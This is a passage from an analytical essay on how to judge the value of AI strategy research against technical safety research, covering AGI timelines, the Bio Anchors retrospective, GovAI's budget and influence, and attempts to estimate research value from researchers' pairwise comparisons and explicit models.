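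The fourth premise is that acting in ignorance is more dangerous than studying. Approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching them badly, can make governments take existential risk less seriously for years. Strategy research, they argue, gives general advice that is less likely to be wrong, and other people have time to correct it before anyone acts. Both halves of this are open to dispute:

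- A general mistake can do more damage than a specific one, because everything below it inherits the error. In the example with two programmes, a wrong finding wastes all 90 remaining units.
- Publication carries risks of its own. One reader argued that public strategy research probably has negative expected value, since good work reveals dangerous information and bad work creates confusion. Rozendal replied with counterexamples, including Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*.
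- Waiting has a price too. One argument in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* is that people who hold back until they are sure may lose their seat at the table, while early movers can frame the debate and get others to improve their ideas.

The authors later narrowed this premise, accepting that observing governments from the inside is fairly safe and informative, and that the danger lies in trying to change things.

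The last premise is that progress at each level of research follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the level above is still unclear and the questions are hard to separate. It speeds up as each result suggests new questions, then slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. At that point, further effort is worth more one level down. Rozendal and colleagues summarize this as a rule: "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information".

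Their curve supports a different conclusion from the one they draw. An S-curve is steepest in the middle, so strategy research in an immature field should have a low immediate return. On a standard logistic curve, for example, the slope four units before or after the midpoint is only about a fourteenth of the slope at the midpoint. Early work may still be worthwhile because it brings the steep part closer, but that is a reason to invest for later years. The symmetry also makes the curve hard to apply, because slow progress fits both a field that has barely started, as the authors believed, and one that has used up its tractable questions, as their critic believed. The authors offer no equation or measurement that could distinguish the two.

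The multiplier model with a free stock of knowledge also counts against their conclusion, because it implies that a small young field should spend a smaller share on strategy than a large one. A small field has less technical work for strategy to improve. The field's immaturity supports their conclusion only if it makes the uncertainty large enough to outweigh this effect.

Rozendal and colleagues name three further conditions but do not settle whether they hold: insights must have enough time to mature, somebody must act on them, and events must not force earlier decisions. They write that if people already ignore existing good advice, money is better spent on persuading them.

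### Whether the argument still holds in 2026

Much more money now depends on the answers than in 2019, when effective altruist spending was about $40 million. Manifund's expected figure for 2026 is $1.85 billion. A finding that made the 2019 money 10 percent more effective was worth about as much as $4 million of extra spending, while one that makes the 2026 money only 1 percent more effective is worth about $18.5 million. Strategy research could therefore be worth more in total than it was in 2019, even if it has become much less informative.

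The number of people doing strategy research doesn't seem to have kept pace. Besides the dozens of people 80,000 Hours mentions, there may be others whose work is never made public. In 2019, one reader of Rozendal and colleagues' work had heard that a fair amount of strategy research was being done privately at places like OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Any estimate of how neglected strategy research is should allow for unpublished work.

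The main reason to doubt that the argument still holds is how little time may be left. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that a high chance of dangerous AI arriving soon would favour acting on the current best guess, but they were too unsure about the date to assume it would arrive soon. If Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is right and the risk is the same every year, AI has about a 16 percent chance of arriving in the next year. A one-year study that held up all other work would then roughly break even in the original example. Ord's forecast gives about a one in five chance over five years, or roughly 4 percent a year, which makes the study easily worth the wait. On either forecast, foundational work that takes many years to affect a decision is harder to justify than it was in 2019.

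*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* argues the opposite, that short timelines make strategy research easier, because predicting 5 to 10 years ahead is easier than predicting 20, and the likely developers and kinds of system are already visible. The argument is fair for identifying the main companies but weaker for predicting how events will unfold. In the discussion below the essay, its author first expected AI to go from unremarkable to controlling the world in a year or two, then replaced this estimate with a median of about three and a half years and a range from six months to 15 years.

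The value of strategy research also depends on how much could be learned by waiting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks into those that developers should address now and those they should defer until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. According to the paper, developers can expect to see deferred risks coming because AI progress doesn't usually involve large sudden jumps, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else. If this is right, some questions that strategists struggle with today will become easier to answer. 80,000 Hours adds that better AI tools may also make strategy research easier, but thinks it unwise to count on this soon. It recommends that some people look ahead while most work on known threats.

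The 2019 conclusion that strategy research should have priority over every other kind now looks too strong. Its reasoning supports the narrower choice of funding short studies of questions that could redirect large budgets, when funders have said in advance what finding would change their minds. A funder can check these conditions before paying for a study, but not how often such studies are right.

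## Why the value of strategy research is hard to measure

Comparing the conclusions of strategy studies with what later happened shows how often the studies were right, but measuring their worth also requires working out who acted differently because of them. Several of the obstacles affect technical research too, where they are easier to overlook.

### Checking a conclusion

Strategic conclusions can't be tested against a benchmark, so the usual way to check them is to wait. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and how fast the supply of computation was growing. Her central estimate for when AGI would arrive was the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), most of her premises held up, but that date now looks about 20 years too late.

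Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent. Effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Trillionfold growth, roughly what Cotra's model requires, takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster rate. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

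Few strategic conclusions get a check this thorough, and even this one is incomplete. The growth rates have been measured, but AGI hasn't arrived, so the retrospective can only compare Cotra's date with other people's current forecasts. If progress stalled for 20 years, the 2050s would look like a good guess again.

Technical research has clearer feedback loops, as the Future of Life Institute noted, but its effect on existential risk is also hard to measure. The AI agents that searched for ways to reduce sycophancy got a score after every attempt, but the score measures sycophancy on a test, and nobody can infer existential risk from it. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes between judging research by seeing that it works and judging it by whether other good researchers consider it good. Only the second is possible for research on aligning superintelligent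 AI, since there is no such system to test. Researchers' reputations then depend on one another's opinions, and a whole field can agree that research is good when it isn't.

Estimating a risk from a test result requires a model that also relies on guesses. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes one by Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. Eleven reviewers reached similar medians, all with high uncertainty. Judging how much a risk matters is strategy research, so a funder needs strategy research to know what a better benchmark score is worth.

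### Other people's decisions

A strategic finding has an effect only when it changes somebody's decision. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. Its staff advised AI companies on their safety frameworks, which set out when a system would be too dangerous and how to keep systems below that point. Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

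If the code lowers the risk, some of the credit may belong to GovAI's research, some to Anderljung's position and some to the other drafters. His position gave him influence, which he might have used just as well with somebody else's research. An evaluator who credited everything to research would overestimate the value of future studies and underestimate the value of getting people appointed to such positions.

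Technical research avoids this obstacle only when the people who invent a method also control the system. A safety team inside an AI company can sometimes use its own method. An academic with the same method has to persuade a developer to adopt it, much as a strategist has to persuade a minister.

A decision that follows a study's advice might have been made without the study. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) revisits a January 2025 report on the international AI summits. It reports that the United Nations has since set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and that the summit organisers have announced hosts through 2028, but that the summits still rely on informal structures and an improvised secretariat. This account is useful, but it can't show which changes would have happened without the 2025 report.

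It is just as hard to know what would have happened without a given piece of technical work. Larks, who reviewed AI safety research for donors, considered MIRI's work basically irreplaceable, but only if MIRI's view of the strategic landscape was correct. At the other extreme, a method that makes chatbots more pleasant to use would probably have appeared soon anyway.

### Rare successes and costly mistakes

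Most strategy papers may be worth little and a few worth a great deal. In the discussion of *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, one participant said they had learned little from most strategy write-ups, and that technical ones more often advanced the field's understanding. But they thought some early strategy papers by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been extremely useful.

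A skew like this makes averages unreliable. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers, of which one is worth 10,000 units and the rest are worth 1 unit each. The average is about 11 units, but an evaluator who reads 50 papers at random has a 95 percent chance of missing the important one and concluding that the average is 1. Technical research has the same problem if one discovery matters more than all the others, though an evaluator may at least recognise a method that works unusually well.

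Some conclusions also have negative value. Rozendal and colleagues quote Bostrom's view that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". Cotra's report shows how an honest mistake could do harm. It put the probability of AGI arriving by the date that is now the median forecast at less than 10 percent. If today's forecasts are right, it should have been about 50 percent. In Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, the value of preparing for a scenario is proportional to its probability, so a funder who relied on the report would have undervalued work on early arrival by a factor of at least five.

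The damage from a wrong forecast depends on what people believed before. Someone who had expected AGI in 2100 would have planned better after reading Cotra, even if her date was off by 20 years. Technical research can also backfire, and a good benchmark score wouldn't reveal that.

### Findings that stay private

An idea raised at a meeting could end up in a government's policy with no trace of its origin. For example, GovAI held a closed reception on safety frameworks in Paris in February 2025, and in September it co-hosted a roundtable of 10 to 15 experts on Britain's position in AI, including whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. Both took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

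Counting only a year's publications misses work that comes out later. During 2025, GovAI also worked on models of how attackers might use AI against the electrical grid or to build new computer worms, and it planned to publish this work in 2026.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for measuring strategy research than technical research. Outsiders can often test a released AI system without knowing how the company trained it, but they can't test a minister's decision to find out which briefing shaped it. Technical researchers keep secrets too, and the survey *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* leaves out "the secret work", along with governance.

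### Asking researchers for comparisons

Without direct measurements, an evaluator can ask informed people for their judgement. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) had six researchers compare 15 documents in pairs and state how many times more valuable one was than the other. The documents ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

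Sempere then combined different routes to the same comparison. If one chain of answers makes a document 60 times as valuable as the reference document, another makes it 20 times and a direct comparison 25 times, his method takes the geometric mean:

(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable one document was than another. For one of them, the most valuable document was worth about 10^5 times as much as the least valuable, and for another more than 10^12 times. They also contradicted themselves. One person's chain of comparisons made one document 400 times as valuable as another, but the same person put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly.

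Gavin Leech gave the widest range and defended it by multiplying three factors. Compared with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a stub in an online wiki might have 100,000 times fewer readers, a subject 1,000 times less important and 1,000 times fewer new points, making it 10^11 times less valuable. The multiplication works if value is proportional to all three factors, but a stub with few readers could still matter a lot if one of them is an official who reads it the night before a vote. Another participant, Linch Zhang, said he had very little intuition for these values unless he had thought hard about specific effects, such as whether a report helped a particular funder make a better decision.

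Jonas Moss treats such answers as a statistical problem in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*. Better statistics can reduce random inconsistency, but they can't remove a mistake that all the respondents share. The result also depends on which average is used. If two equally credible people value a paper at 1 and 10,000, the geometric mean is 100, but the expected value is about 5,000.

In a second experiment, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere recruited six researchers to value nine grants. They used the comparison app and then compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind. The two methods often produced 90 percent ranges that didn't overlap, even for the same person and grant. Some grants got negative values, which can't be meaningfully combined using a geometric mean, so part of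 the aggregation failed.

Many participants assigned most of the value to a single grant. One gave 71 percent of the total to a grant for research on the global politics of AI by GovAI, then at Oxford. After an hour's discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped. Sempere treats this as weak evidence of accuracy, because people may converge through shared knowledge or social pressure. Some of the overlap also came from very wide ranges, such as one participant's final range of 0.1 to 1,000 for a grant.

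### An explicit estimate, with two slips

For important decisions, Sempere prefers to estimate each step between the work and its effect. He tried this quickly for GovAI, first guessing a single number for each step and then a range. The averages in the right-hand column are calculated from his ranges.

| Step | Single guess | 90 percent range | Average of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% |
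| If so, somebody builds it in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well by | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| Reduction in existential risk | 16 basis points | | 5 basis points |

Sempere reports 8.1 basis points for the single guesses and 52 for the ranges. The 8.1 is half what his inputs imply, apparently because he multiplied by the initial 50 percent chance of success as well as by the 5-point improvement. The 52 is ten times too high, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. With both figures corrected, GovAI looks about three times worse using ranges than using single guesses, whereas he concluded that it looked about six times better.

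GovAI still looks like an excellent investment on the corrected figures because its budget was small. But the result depends mostly on the last input, which Sempere based mainly on GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, having become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere's estimate therefore largely measures the value of influence and reveals little about GovAI's research findings.

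### Output against budget

Larks took a more traditional approach. In yearly reviews from 2016 to 2021, he read a large part of the field's output, judged what each organisation had produced and compared it with the organisation's budget. Small groups that published a lot did well by this method. In one review, he called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's productivity especially noteworthy because other groups' budgets were about ten times larger.

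Larks's first review concentrated on published papers and left out conferences and most outreach. He tried to judge whether other researchers would have written each paper anyway. He valued technical papers highly because new theorems build on old ones, while a new overview for newcomers often just replaces an older one. These choices favour technical research over private advice, regardless of which is more valuable. He acknowledged that he relied on judgement, writing in one review that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". He later stopped writing the reviews because he found the work painful and never knew how many people it helped.

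Dividing costs by outputs without reading the papers would be much worse. GovAI listed 28 publications for 2025, which comes to $425,000 each. But the money also paid for fellowships, advice and a new office, and one of the 28 papers had 44 authors, most of them from outside GovAI. The number of fellows is also uncertain, since the annual report gives 74 in one place and 81 in another. GovAI tracks what fellows do next, and about 60 percent settle into longer-term AI governance work within a year. To credit the fellowship with those careers, an evaluator would need to know how many similar applicants found such work without it.

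### Asking decision-makers and tracing decisions

A survey could ask officials and funders what changed their minds, but respondents would interpret the size of a change differently. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which compares the value of different outcomes, included improving policy by 5 percent. One commenter thought a grantmaker with $8 million might manage that, given how influential the best think tanks seem. Another replied that a few dozen good explanatory videos would be enough, because the US government's competence on existential risk from AI was close to zero, so a 5 percent improvement would be tiny. Asking about a specific choice, such as whether an official changed a clause after reading a report, would avoid this problem, although people may misremember or flatter the researchers who ask.

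A case study can check such answers against documents. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a report caused a government to adopt a rule, and then finds the report's wording in the rule. If shared wording has an 80 percent chance of appearing when a report was the cause and a 30 percent chance otherwise, the probability rises to:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

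The matching text doubles the probability but leaves it below one half, because officials often borrow words to justify what they already meant to do. A dated memo opposing the rule before the report came out would be better evidence. (All these numbers are invented.)

Researchers can also review their own past work, as Crick (2026) does for three joint projects on AI research and policy in *Seven years of AI research*. He found that the same paper can seem insightful in one paragraph and outdated in the next, and that the value of such work depends on timing as much as content. An evaluator should therefore judge a paper by what it contributed when decisions were being made. Otherwise, a study that was useful in 2019 would be marked down for not predicting the situation in 2026.

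### Whether to use numbers at all

Sempere argues that explicit estimates are easier to scrutinise and challenge. His GovAI calculation supports this, since readers can see both slips only because he wrote down his inputs.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a further reason. People who reject a rough forecast still have to act on some belief, and many assume by default that nothing unusual will happen. Cotra's approach was also easy to correct. Putting measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of her model moved its forecast for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

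A reply, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, accepts that such an estimate can have some value in private, among people fully aware of its limits, but calls it a mistake to publish one with so many caveats. Its author has more than once left a number out of a report for this reason. The objection has some merit, because people repeat a date much more widely than its caveats. The objection is weaker for a grantmaker's internal estimate, which only people who can question the inputs will use.

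Critics also worry that relying on numbers steers money towards whatever is easy to count. QARYs, for instance, don't count the value of a campaign that changes a law. A reader of Rozendal and colleagues similarly complained that donors favour simple arguments that are easy to follow, because they find abstract work hard to evaluate, and that the field therefore prepares only for dangers that many people can understand. The reader wanted very large funders to spend a little on projects that most people consider crazy.

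Suppose the average project of either kind is worth 1, and an evaluator scores one technical project and one strategy project at 3. If technical scores are fairly reliable, the evaluator might estimate the technical project's value by moving 80 percent of the way from the average to the score, which gives 2.6. If strategy scores are mostly noise, the evaluator might move only 10 percent of the way, which gives 1.2. A funder would then be right to pick the technical project, because good strategy projects are harder to identify. But this doesn't show that strategy research is worth less on average, because the reliability of the scores doesn't affect the average.

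The case for numerical estimates would be stronger if separate groups independently reached similar figures and those figures predicted later evaluations better than unaided judgement did. Critics would have more support if funders who adopted scoring moved money towards work with countable outputs and later found that their most valuable grants had scored poorly.

Testing whether written estimates help funders choose better grants would take years if the test relied on the grants' final results. Suppose one grant in 100 leads to a major success, and using written estimates would raise that to two in 100. An experiment would need about 2,300 grants chosen with estimates and 2,300 chosen without them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Sempere guesses that effective altruist funders make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, so the experiment would need all of their grants for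 5 to 15 years.

A quicker experiment could measure whether research changes decisions. Funders would write down their planned allocations, and a random half would then receive a new strategy study. Everyone would revise their plans before the other half saw the study. The difference between the groups would show how much the study changed the allocations, but not whether it improved them.
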